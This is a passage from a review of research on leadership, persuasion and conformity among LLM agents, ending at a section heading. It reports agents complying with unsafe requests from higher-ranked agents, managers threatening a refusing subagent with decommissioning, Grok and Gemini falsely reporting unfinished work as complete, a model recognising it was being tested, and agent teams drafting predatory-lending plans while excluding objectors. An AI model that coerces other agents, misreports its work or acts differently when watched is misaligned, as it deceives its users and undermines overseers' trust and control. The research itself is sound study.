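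The gaps are only a few percentage points, and subordinates still refused at least 88% of their boss's unsafe requests. But the relative increase can be large, as with GPT-4.1, whose compliance rose about 60%, from 6.1% of requests to 9.8%. Larger models were generally less sensitive to rank. A boss's advantage in persuasion was 6.1 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points with the 70B version.

These tests had no condition with two agents of equal rank, so they can't show whether a boss gains influence or a subordinate loses it. Human annotators agreed with the judge, GPT-5, in only 83% of the persuasion cases and 80% of the compliance cases. If its errors are equally common for bosses and subordinates, the true gaps are probably larger than the measured ones. But if GPT-5 is more inclined to rate a boss's argument as successful, part of the measured gap comes from that bias.

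Vijjini and colleagues also described the effects in the prompt and told the agents not to show them. With GPT-5, unsafe compliance fell to 0.3% or less, and persuasion fell below 2% for both bosses and subordinates. This correction is arguably too strong, since an agent that almost nobody can persuade will also ignore good advice.

So far there is little evidence that a leader gains influence by arguing for longer. In Vijjini and colleagues' study, persuasion and compliance rates peaked at turn 5 and then fell slightly. Agreement with the authorities in Choi and colleagues' study barely changed after turn 4. *I Want to Break Free! (2024)*, in which models played a prison guard and a prisoner, found a similar pattern when the persuader had the lower rank. When a Llama 3 prisoner persuaded the guard, it did so in the first third of the conversation in 87% of cases if the goal was extra time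 in the yard, and in 66% if the goal was escape.

### Why the listener matters more than the speaker

Ability is harder to study than rank, because a more capable model may be more persuasive, harder to persuade, or both. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, separated these two effects by pairing models without titles and having each pair swap roles. They tested seven open models: Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

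Both models first labelled the same text and gave an explanation. The tasks were deciding whether a statement was positive or negative, whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes or no, and whether a comment was sarcastic. If the labels differed, the listener received both answers and explanations and chose again. Laustsen and colleagues repeated each round ten times and measured the leader effect as the change in how likely the listener was to choose the speaker's label, compared with when it answered alone.

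If a model never calls a comment sarcastic when alone but does so in 7 of 10 runs after reading another model's argument, the shift is 0.7. If it says "sarcastic" in 4 of 10 runs alone and 1 of 10 after the argument, the shift is −0.3, which counts as backfiring. The influence score is the average of the positive shifts, adjusted to run from 0 to 1. A separate score measures backfiring.

Among the largest models from each family, most influence scores were above 0.5, so a single opposing message was often enough to change the answer. The scores depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Susceptibility, a model's average score as a listener, had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness, its average score as a speaker. Gemma 27B yielded to nearly every other model, with a susceptibility between 0.78 and 0.89 on the three tasks, while gpt-oss-20b's susceptibility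 on sarcasm was only 0.28.

Across the four large models and three tasks, models that were more consistent alone tended to be more susceptible, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, but it was most susceptible on this task. A likely reason is that consistency can reflect habit instead of knowledge. For 92% of the sarcasm texts, Gemma 27B gave one particular label in every run, although the dataset is roughly balanced between the two labels. A developer who picks a model as a reviewer because its answers are consistent may therefore get one that drops its objections at the first reply.

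Model size was also a poor predictor of influence. In pairs of different-sized models from the Gemma and Llama families, the smaller model influenced the larger one about as much as the larger influenced it, or more. Qwen 7B, however, had little influence on Qwen 72B. Smaller speakers also caused more backfiring, perhaps because their explanations were worse.

The speaker's arguments still mattered. Laustsen and colleagues tested this on the sarcasm task by swapping the answers of Llama 70B and gpt-oss-20b, so that each model saw its own label and explanation as the other's, and the other's as its own. Both models still gave more weight to the answer that gpt-oss-20b had written. Its explanations averaged 23 words and Llama's averaged 7, but they also contained more reasoning. The models may therefore have been responding to length, an effect that Ko and colleagues found with scripted adversaries,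 or to the reasoning itself.

A model's susceptibility can also change with what is in its prompt. Qwen 72B's influence score with Llama 70B as the speaker was 0.13 on sarcasm, but it rose to 0.76 when Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen's own earlier answer from its prompt. Llama 70B's score stayed at 0.53 in the reverse test. Models like Qwen seem much harder to influence when their prompt includes their own earlier answer. A subagent that starts with only its orchestrator's brief has no earlier answer, so it may be easier to lead than an agent that has already worked on the problem.

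Llama 70B was more susceptible to other models than to copies of itself, while gpt-oss-20b was less susceptible to other models. This fits poorly with the idea that models are generally easier to persuade with text from their own family. But two copies can disagree only on texts that the model labels inconsistently, so the tests with copies used a different and probably harder set of texts.

Giving way sometimes helped. After the exchange, models generally did better on sarcasm, the hardest task, and worse on sentiment, where they had less to learn from each other. Small listeners gained more from large speakers than large listeners did from small speakers. A model's size may therefore indicate how useful its advice is, even though it doesn't predict whether another model will take it.

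These results come from compressed versions of open models that chose between two labels after one exchange. The scores also give equal weight to common and rare kinds of disagreement, so an influence score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a deployed agent would change its answer in half its disagreements.

### When the subordinate refuses

The experiments so far mostly test whether the follower gives way. In 2026, CaML (Compassion in Machine Learning) tested how a leader behaves when the follower doesn't comply. Its Manager Coercion Bench puts a model in an office where it depends on another agent, Atlas, for a simple task, such as tidying a spreadsheet. Atlas always politely declines, and the model knows that Atlas will be decommissioned for failing to do the work. The model can message Atlas again, report the task as complete or, in most versions, report it as failed.

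CaML rated the pressure in each message on a nine-level scale, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence. The instructions did not ask for pressure. Each of six models had 30 conversations per version of the test, with up to 12 turns per conversation.

In the default version, the model was a coordinator with no authority over Atlas. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made existential threats in 89 of a combined 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 generally went no further than rewording the task, and made one such threat in a combined 60 conversations, during a later replication.

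Models made threats more often when they had more authority. In versions where the models couldn't see the ladder, the four that made threats did so in 109 of 240 conversations (45%) as coordinators and 166 of 240 as managers. Gemini was the exception, because it already threatened Atlas in most conversations as a coordinator. The rate for coordinators was higher (74%) in the default version, where models had to label their own messages with a rung. Seeing a list of ways to escalate may have encouraged some of them to escalate.

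Only Grok and Gemini misreported, claiming that the work was done when it wasn't. Each did so in at least 20 of 30 conversations when it had no way to report failure. When CaML added that option, Grok stopped misreporting and Gemini did it in only one of 30 conversations. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek threatened Atlas but didn't misreport, so a manager's honesty towards its user is weak evidence of how it treats its subagents. The option to report failure didn't reduce the threats.

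The split between developers may partly reflect the choice of model for Atlas, which was Claude Haiku 4.5 in nearly every version. The Claude managers were therefore dealing with a model from their own family, while the others mostly weren't. CaML tried giving Atlas a model from the manager's own family only for Grok and Gemini. Because Atlas never gives in, the test also can't show whether threats would make a real subordinate comply.

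Evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested, is a further problem. The scenario, in which a colleague refuses a trivial task without a good reason and faces destruction for it, is not very realistic. DeepSeek was the only one of the six models whose full reasoning CaML could read. As a manager, it recognised the test in 10 of 30 conversations and tended to make existential threats in those, so some of the threats may be a performance for an expected audience. As a coordinator, it recognised the test in 4 of 30 conversations, but its escalation stayed close to the maximum, which suggests that awareness doesn't account for all of its behaviour. For the other five models, CaML could count only the cases where they mentioned a test openly, so this experiment can't rule out that the Claude models showed restraint partly because they recognised the test.

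## Teams with an appointed, elected or emergent leader

The experiments described so far measure whether one agent gives way to another. People who deploy a team usually care more about whether it does its job better with a leader. Several experiments test this by giving similar teams the same task with and without a leader. Most record the team's results but not how often followers adopted the leader's proposals, so a good result may be due to the leader's authority, its plan or better communication.

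### A leader named in one sentence

An early study, *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), put three agents in a simulated apartment to do housework. To prepare afternoon tea, for instance, the agents had to find items such as juice and wine and carry them to the coffee table. Each agent saw only the room it was in. At each time step, the agents took turns sending messages, and then each chose an action.

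Without a leader, agents repeated each other's messages and sometimes sent a third agent conflicting orders. The researchers appointed a leader by adding a sentence to the prompt that named Agent 1 as the leader who coordinates the task. When GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 led a mixed team, more than 60% of the leader's messages gave directions or help, and the other agents gave fewer orders than they did without a leader.

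The effect on completion time was smaller. These are the averages for teams of three GPT-4 agents:

| Organisation | Steps to finish | Tokens exchanged per step |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| Appointed leader | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Appointed leader whom others may correct | 50.7 | 63.5 |
| Elected leader | 49.2 | 135.0 |

GPT-4 teams were about 5% faster with an appointed leader, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20 over 20 runs per condition). GPT-3.5 teams were about 10% faster with a leader, a difference that is just statistically significant in a one-sided test for improvement.

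Teams that elected a new leader every ten steps or so finished 10% sooner than teams with an appointed one, but they exchanged roughly twice as much text in total. It isn't clear whether voting helped, because only the election prompt included an instruction for the other agents to obey the leader. The votes also looked fairly arbitrary. One agent won support for a sensible reason, that it had found a needed item, but another was nominated for proposing a search strategy that it had never proposed.

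In a team of one GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 agents, appointing GPT-4 as leader cut the time from 81.1 steps to 73.3, and appointing a GPT-3.5 agent cut it to 75.7, so most of the gain came from having any leader. That didn't hold in a team of five, which took 42.7 steps without a leader, 39.7 under GPT-4 and 48.5 under GPT-3.5. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Guo and colleagues also had three people take the leader's place in the GPT-4 team. The human-led teams finished sooner than those led by GPT-4 and needed less communication. Three runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the followers did take direction and that GPT-4's directions weren't very good.

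### Elections at a shared lake

The largest reported benefit of leadership comes from a fishing simulation called AgentElect. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's capacity. The simulation ends if the stock falls below about 5 tons.

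This is a social dilemma, because each agent gains from a bigger catch but all of them lose if the lake empties. The most that each agent can take while the lake still refills is:

sustainable catch = (S × ρ − M) / (k × ρ)

S is the current stock, ρ the growth factor, M the lake's capacity and k the number of agents. With a full lake, eight agents and the average growth factor of 2, each agent can take up to (200 − 100) / 16 = 6.25 tons. With 20 agents, the limit is 2.5 tons.

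Each month has four main phases:

1. **Policy:** four candidates each write an agenda with their principles, catch quotas and plans for enforcement.
2. **Election:** the other agents read the agendas in random order and vote. The candidate with the most votes wins.
3. **Harvest:** every agent privately chooses its catch, with the winner's agenda in its prompt. The leader sees the true figures and writes a report on them, which may be false.
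4. **Discussion:** the leader opens a conversation about the harvest and what to do next. The agents then note down lessons for the following month.

The candidates are given different personalities through their instructions. A competitive candidate is told to do better than the others, an individualistic one to consider only its own catch, a prosocial one to aim for everybody to do well, and an altruistic one to sacrifice its own catch for the group. The voters get no such instructions. For comparison, some groups have one fixed leader who writes the agenda every month, and others have no leader or agenda.

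Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with leaderless groups. Their detailed results seem to support smaller gains of about 43% in welfare and 58% in survival time, when each combination of model, group size and honesty setting is given equal weight.

Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives the total catch in tons for agents instructed to be honest, with the number of months survived (out of six) in brackets.

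| Model and group size | No leader | Fixed competitive leader | Fixed prosocial leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 118 (1.9) | 101 (1.1) | 221 (5.8) | 179 (4.5) |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 153 (3.5) | 100 (1.0) | 173 (6.0) | 178 (5.4) |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 100 (1.0) | 105 (1.5) | 173 (6.0) | 161 (5.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 114 (5.9) | 100 (1.0) | 224 (6.0) | 213 (5.7) |

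Leaders solved different problems for different models. Without a leader, GPT-4o groups overfished and soon emptied the lake. Leaderless Gemini groups nearly always kept the fish from running out, but they caught only about 19 tons a month when they could have taken around 50, so leaders helped by getting them to fish more. Eight GPT-4.1 agents gained much less from having a leader. When the prompt allowed them to deceive each other, elections raised their catch by only 5% and didn't help them survive longer.

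Elected groups did 16.7% better than groups with fixed leaders, but the fixed-leader average covers all four types of leader, including the competitive ones who ruined the lake almost at once. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader caught more than elected groups in seven of the eight combinations. An election therefore looks most useful when a developer doesn't know which agent would lead well.

Competitive candidates often received no votes, but selfish candidates were fairly easy to spot because they hardly hid their intentions. One individualistic candidate, which had permission to deceive, wrote in its agenda that it would look for ways to "bend the rules in my favor without getting caught". A bad candidate might be harder to spot in a real deployment such as the AI Village, where agents have also elected a leader.

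The collapses under competitive leaders are weaker evidence than they seem that agents follow a leader into overfishing, because the leader could cause a collapse even if no one followed it. With Gemini, the competitive leader's own catch averaged about 65 tons, enough to empty the lake even if the other seven agents had each taken a sustainable 5 tons.

### The leader or the plan

In AgentElect, groups with a leader differ from leaderless groups not only in having a leader but also in having a shared agenda, because every agent reads the leader's policy before it fishes. The experiment has no condition in which agents receive a common agenda without a leader, so it can't separate the effect of the agenda from the effect of the leader's role.

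The order of the phases suggests that the agenda matters a lot. Leaderless agents first talk after their first harvest, and all the leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first month, before they could agree on a limit. If each agent takes 5 tons, a sensible quota for a group of eight, 20 agents take the whole 100 tons. These groups may have needed only a number that everybody could see, which a line in the prompt could have supplied.

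Groups in a simulation called Port of Mars meet to plan before they act whether or not they have a leader, which makes them a useful comparison. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had five Gemini 1.5 Flash agents run a settlement on Mars for nine rounds. In each round, an agent divides its time between maintaining the shared infrastructure and collecting resources that earn it points. If the infrastructure fails, the game ends and nobody wins. The agents ranged from competitive to altruistic. Without a leader, 81% of groups survived.

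Slumbers and colleagues then made one agent the leader and varied who knew about it:

- **Only the leader knew:** it could tell the others if it wanted to. About 67% of groups survived.
- **Everyone knew:** about 83% survived.
- **Everyone except the leader knew:** about 67% survived.

These rates are averages over games in which each of the five agents took a turn as leader. Groups with a recognised leader did better than groups in which only some of the agents knew about the leader, but hardly any better than groups with no leader. Slumbers and colleagues' conclusion that a recognised leader helps a group to survive is therefore true mainly of the first comparison. When groups already had a way to make a common plan, adding a leader brought almost no further benefit. This fits the idea that much of the gain in AgentElect came from the agenda, although the two simulations differ in too many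 other ways to settle the question.

Partial knowledge of the leader seems to have done harm. Agents who believe someone else is in charge may wait for directions that never come, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The best kind of leader also differs between simulations. In Port of Mars, groups survived less often the more altruistic their leader was. Selfish leaders told the others to put the settlement first while planning to contribute very little themselves, and this seems to have worked. An altruistic leader already contributed a lot, so it had little more to give. The result probably differs from the lake simulation's because a competitive fisher can empty most of the lake in one turn, while a selfish leader in Port of Mars mostly withholds its own work and may persuade the others to add more work than it withholds.

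### Leaders that did not help

Anthropic ran a much larger test of a leader named in a prompt, using game-building swarms of 10 to 80 agents. Naming one agent as CEO made little difference, and the choice of model had a much clearer effect than the choice of prompt. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and left most of them unfinished, while newer models completed most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by having each agent keep to its own files, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with a lot of shared work.

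The CEO might still have affected how the agents worked together. Anthropic's pull request figures average over the three kinds of prompt, so they can't show whether swarms with a CEO finished more of their work. Game quality is also a poor measure of leadership here. Anthropic writes that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. A CEO running on the same model as its subordinates shares that taste, so it could coordinate them better without improving the games.

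Leaders can also emerge without being named in a prompt. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could solve a problem alone. The agents had no assigned roles. An agent counted as an emergent leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. Roughly a quarter of runs had such a leader.

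| Type of problem | Success with an emergent leader (%) | Success without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Combining results, such as finding the largest number | 56.8 | 62.1 |
| Exchanging results with neighbours, such as running totals | 23.5 | 59.0 |
| Reorganising all the data, such as sorting it | 0.0 | 33.3 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that on the hardest problems the leader receives more data than it can handle. This is plausible, but the comparison may also reflect team size. To count as a leader, an agent has to receive more than 75% of the messages in a team of two, but only more than 1.5% in a team of 100. Larger teams also fail much more often. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100. Emergent leaders could therefore be more common in failed runs without causing the failures.

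The number of messages an agent receives also reflects its central position more than its influence, because an agent that collects everybody's numbers may never propose anything. When 20 agents looked for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to Agent 0. Their instructions were the same apart from their agent number and data, and some of the prompts in the benchmark suggested finding a leader or coordinator. The agents probably all chose Agent 0 because the lowest agent number is an obvious pick, not because it persuaded them.

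A central agent can still work well on some problems. In one run, five agents had to compute an average. They all sent their results to Agent 0, which calculated the answer and sent it back, and everyone checked and submitted it within four rounds.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 teams a round to discuss strategy before exchanging any data. This raised success from 39.9% to 47.2% on the middle group of problems and from 11.5% to 17.8% on the hardest. The researchers ran each configuration only once, but here again, time to make a common plan helped teams with no appointed leader.

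### Better at business, worse at ethics

A team may do its job better and still do something its developer wouldn't want. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams whose members had roles with a single agent running on the same model. One kind of team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and produced a business proposal. The other was a software team in which a project manager divided the work among coders.

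The researchers designed 12 tasks in which the profitable choice and the ethical choice conflict. They based the ten consultancy tasks on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. For these tasks, language models graded each proposal on its business value and how well it followed principles from Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's own standard for its models. To make the comparison with a single agent fairer, they gave that agent a list of the team's roles and asked it to simulate their deliberations.

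With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than a single agent. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

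The single agent's average lead in ethics was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this lead came from refusals, which get a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents, but the lead was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also gave the single agent's proposals better ethics scores.

Shen and colleagues give two explanations. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, focused on those jobs and neglected the wider problem. Agents also differed in the weight they gave to ethics, and those that ignored it stopped writing to agents that objected or refused to take part. This made the agent that compiled the final proposal less likely to receive the objections. As in the hidden-profile tasks, a lone agent failed to change the decision, but here the others stopped writing to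 it.

The effect did not depend on having a bad boss. Shen and colleagues explain in their summary of the study that it made little difference whether the consultancy was flat, hierarchical, arranged around a hub or connected at random. The choice of model mattered more. Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed a much smaller ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Models from other companies also had a smaller gap, but they followed the constitution less closely to begin with. A developer therefore can't assume either that a team will be as ethical as its members or that it will be worse.

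### Titles and powers

The leaders in these experiments have very different powers. The leader in Guo and colleagues' study, the CEO in Anthropic's swarms and the leader in Port of Mars had only a title. The prompt might give the other agents a reason to obey, but if they didn't, the leader could only send another message.

AgentElect's leaders had somewhat more power, because the software put their agenda into every agent's prompt and showed the leaders the true catches. In their agendas, leaders promised penalties for overfishing, such as smaller quotas in later months, but they couldn't enforce anything because each agent still chose its own catch in private.

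In Shen and colleagues' software team, only the project manager could decide who worked on what. It split the task into parts and assigned them through a ticketing system. But the coders approved each other's work, and the manager could not veto it. An orchestrator that creates and briefs its own subagents has more control than this manager had.

This difference affects how to interpret an adoption rate. Agents that follow the suggestions of a CEO with only a title had other options and chose to follow, but a coder that completes the only ticket it has may not have had a real alternative. A rate near 100% would then be weak evidence that the coder defers readily. To measure deference to a leader with real powers, an experimenter has to give the follower another reasonable option, such as following a conflicting instruction from the user.

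An agent can also have power without a title. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, agents shaped the proposal by choosing whom to email, and they didn't need to persuade the colleagues they left out. To learn who leads a team, developers should therefore look at who controls the tasks and the flow of messages as well as at the job titles in the prompt. An experiment could test how much each power matters by keeping the sentence that names a CEO and adding one power at a time, first the right to assign work and then the right to reject it.

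## Large populations: majorities and committed minorities

In a population of hundreds of agents, almost none can brief or argue with all the others. An agent can still help lead the population by belonging to a majority that others join, or by repeating one choice until the rest adopt it. Researchers study both with tasks simple enough to repeat thousands of times. Most of these tasks have no right answer, so an agent that follows can't be doing so because others know better.

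### Two standard set-ups

In repeated-choice experiments, every agent holds one of two options. The software picks an agent at random, shows it what all the others currently choose and asks it to choose again, then repeats this with another agent.

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and can't see what the rest of the population does. Each agent says a word from a short list. In the usual version, both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings. If nearly all meetings end in a match, the population has formed a convention, although its members were only trying to match one partner at a time.

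### The pull of a majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on a repeated-choice task. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. The prompt listed the other agents as "friends", each with a random name and its current choice, and asked the agent which option it wanted to support. It offered no reward for agreeing and didn't tell the agent to follow anyone. The options were the letters "k" and "z", and the software kept swapping which letter stood for which option, so a shared preference for one letter couldn't be mistaken for influence.

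The researchers described the state of the group with one number:

m = (agents choosing option 1 − agents choosing option 2) / all agents

An even split gives m = 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The probability that an agent picks option 1 then roughly follows an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

Tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. An agent with β = 0 picks a side at random, and one with a very large β always joins the bigger side. The curve gives 50% at an even split, so any excess over 50% is the majority's influence.

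Physicists use the same curve to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says that all the models followed this law. But the study reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and went against small majorities to some extent.

Suppose that 30 of 50 agents choose option 1, so m = 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent picks option 1 with probability ½ × [tanh(0.4) + 1] = 0.69. That is more than the option's current 60% share, so its majority tends to grow. If all the agents repeatedly chose again at the same time, the option's average share would rise from 60% to 69%, 82% and 93%, then level off at about 98%. With β = 0.5, the next agent picks option 1 only 55% of the time, so the majority tends to disappear. The threshold is β = 1, where agents in an almost evenly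 split group pick an option with a probability about equal to its share.

A large majority is still not a consensus. Even when all the others agree, an agent with β = 2 picks the other option 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 then has about one stray at any moment, so it will soon reach a moment with none. A group of 1,000 has about 18, and waiting for all of them to fall into line at once would take practically forever. De Marzo and colleagues derive an approximate condition for quick consensus in a group of N agents:

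β > ½ × ln N

The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The majority force of most models also weakened as groups grew, which made consensus in large groups even harder. The models did about equally well on simple counting tasks of different lengths, so the weakening doesn't seem to come from trouble counting a longer list of names.

With 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The researchers estimated that the largest group that can reliably agree is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for reliable agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. Models with higher MMLU scores could generally agree in larger groups.

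These limits describe unanimity, so they are not a safety margin. A group far above its limit can still have nearly everyone on one side. For example, 980 of 1,000 agents could adopt a bad plan. The timing result for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents also comes from a single run, and all ten models date from 2023 or 2024.

The prompt also left out the agent's own current choice. Laustsen and colleagues found that Qwen 72B became much easier to influence when its earlier answer was missing from the prompt. Agents that keep a record of their own work may therefore be less likely to follow a majority than the agents in this experiment.

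### Groups that settle against their own preference

Agents usually have some preference between real options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They added a bias, h, to the curve:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × (m + h)) + 1]

A positive h means the model prefers the first option. If this bias is strong enough, the group always ends up with the preferred option. If it is weak compared with the majority force, the group can settle on either option, depending on where it starts.

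With β = 2, the boundary between the two cases is at h ≈ 0.27. An agent with that bias picks its preferred option about 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. With any weaker bias, a large enough initial majority for the other option can persist.

This happened with 50 Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, groups consistently moved to the first option. When 90% of the agents started with the second, nearly every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups ended up with renewables whatever the starting split. The researchers' model predicts that groups of Gemma 3 27B agents can get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

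The study calls such an outcome "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group settles on an option against its own preference. Some of the pairs of options are harmless, such as cats and dogs. Testing a model alone doesn't show which option a group of its copies will keep once most of them hold it.

### How group size changes a bias

In the naming game, a group's preference can differ from its members' even without a lopsided start. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 points for a match and deducted 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembered its last five meetings.

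Calling a language model for every move in a large population would cost too much. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers at most five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to say each word with each memory, then simulated populations from those probabilities. Smaller tests with live models gave closely matching results.

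They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on 11 word pairs, most of them related to social stereotypes. In populations of 24, interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- **Amplified:** GPT-4o and Llama agents had a mild initial preference for "Mexican" over "American", and their populations had a stronger one.
- **Created:** agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed populations that favoured "African".
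- **Reversed:** single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

A standard naming-game model, in which every agent has a fixed bias, predicts only the amplification. The other two effects are possible because a language model's bias changes with its memory. The researchers measured individual bias from agents' first choices, when their memories were empty. After that, an agent responds to the words it has said and heard, and it may react more strongly to one word than to the other.

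Larger populations also had more predictable outcomes. With three GPT-4o agents, "African" won against "White" in 60% of the runs that reached consensus. It won 72% with 10 agents, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Chance in the first few meetings can decide which word takes over in a small group, but its effects average out in a large one, where even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

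A developer who tests three agents and sees a 60–40 split may therefore not expect 1,000 of them to always go the same way.

In the repeated-choice experiments, by contrast, large groups found it harder to agree. This is probably because the list in an agent's context grows with the group in repeated choice, and the majority force weakens, while an agent in the naming game remembers five meetings however large the population is. Still, large Llama populations in the naming game never settled on a word for "old" and "young" or for "less" and "more".

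### How a few fixed agents can lead many

When a committed agent and an uncommitted agent make different choices, only the uncommitted one might change, which gives the committed minority an advantage. If that minority is large enough, the population reaches a tipping point and switches to the minority's choice.

De Marzo and colleagues extend their formula to groups with stubborn agents. For a model with β = 2 and no bias, it implies that about 10 stubborn agents can overturn an established choice among 50 ordinary ones. With β = 3, it takes about 16. A stronger pull towards the majority therefore makes an established choice harder to overturn, whether good or bad.

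Once a group has tipped, it can stay that way after the stubborn agents leave, because the ordinary agents now form a self-sustaining majority. In the study's demonstration, Gemma agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left, but this took 35 stubborn agents among 50 ordinary ones, a large minority. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. The study also reports cases in which fewer than 10% were enough.

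The size of the minority needed in the naming game also varies widely. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 25% for human groups. The paper also cites an experiment in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), where it ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the language model. It is therefore unsafe to apply one model's tipping point to another.

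*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports such a takeover in a run from August 2026. Bin Tareaf let 24 Qwen3-32B agents settle on a name, then had six of them promote a different one without ever switching. The new name had replaced the old one after 162 interactions, or about 13 or 14 per agent. Correlated choice doesn't easily explain this, because the agents had settled on the old name when left to themselves.

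This is one run of one model, and Bin Tareaf chose it as an illustration because the takeover succeeded. Bin Tareaf tested minorities of 10% to 40% to estimate each model's tipping point, the smallest minority that won at least half the time. It was 20% for two models, including Qwen3-32B, and 30% or 40% for five. Two others never tipped at any size tested. The illustrated run had a minority of six in 24, or 25%, which was already above that model's estimated tipping point.

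The same study also shows that correlated choices in a naming game can easily look like negotiation. In five models, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order, these models took 75 to 129 interactions to form a convention, instead of 50, the minimum the test could detect. They still chose the same name as before, so the copies shared a preference for the name itself, but they now had to negotiate somewhat to reach it.

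A minority's chances also depend on what it proposes. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents using the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded. The table gives the median share of committed agents, across word pairs, needed to overturn each word when any agent could meet any other. The preferred word is the one the population usually chooses without interference.

| Model | To overturn the preferred word (%) | To overturn the other word (%) |
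|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 10.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5 | 23.0 |
| Phi-4 | 28.8 | 26.2 |

For Llama, a handful of committed agents can move thousands of others to the word those others already prefer, but this is weak evidence of how well the minority leads. The left-hand column, where the minority works against the population's preference, measures influence better. In a few Llama conditions, the population abandoned the established word even without committed agents, so Passaro and colleagues left those conditions out.

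The committed agents' position in the network mattered even more than their number. The researchers also placed the agents on a network in which most had few contacts but some, called hubs, had many. Across all models and words, the median critical share was 35% when the committed agents had the fewest contacts, 16% when they had random positions and 3% when they were the hubs. A committed hub repeats its word to many partners, and each of them passes it on.

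An orchestrator that exchanges messages with all its subagents is also a hub. If the result carries over, the orchestrator's fixed choices should spread more easily than a subagent's, even if it had no authority to give orders. But the agents in these simulations chose between two words and remembered only five meetings, while a real subagent has a task and other information to weigh against its orchestrator's choice.

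### When the stronger model's label wins

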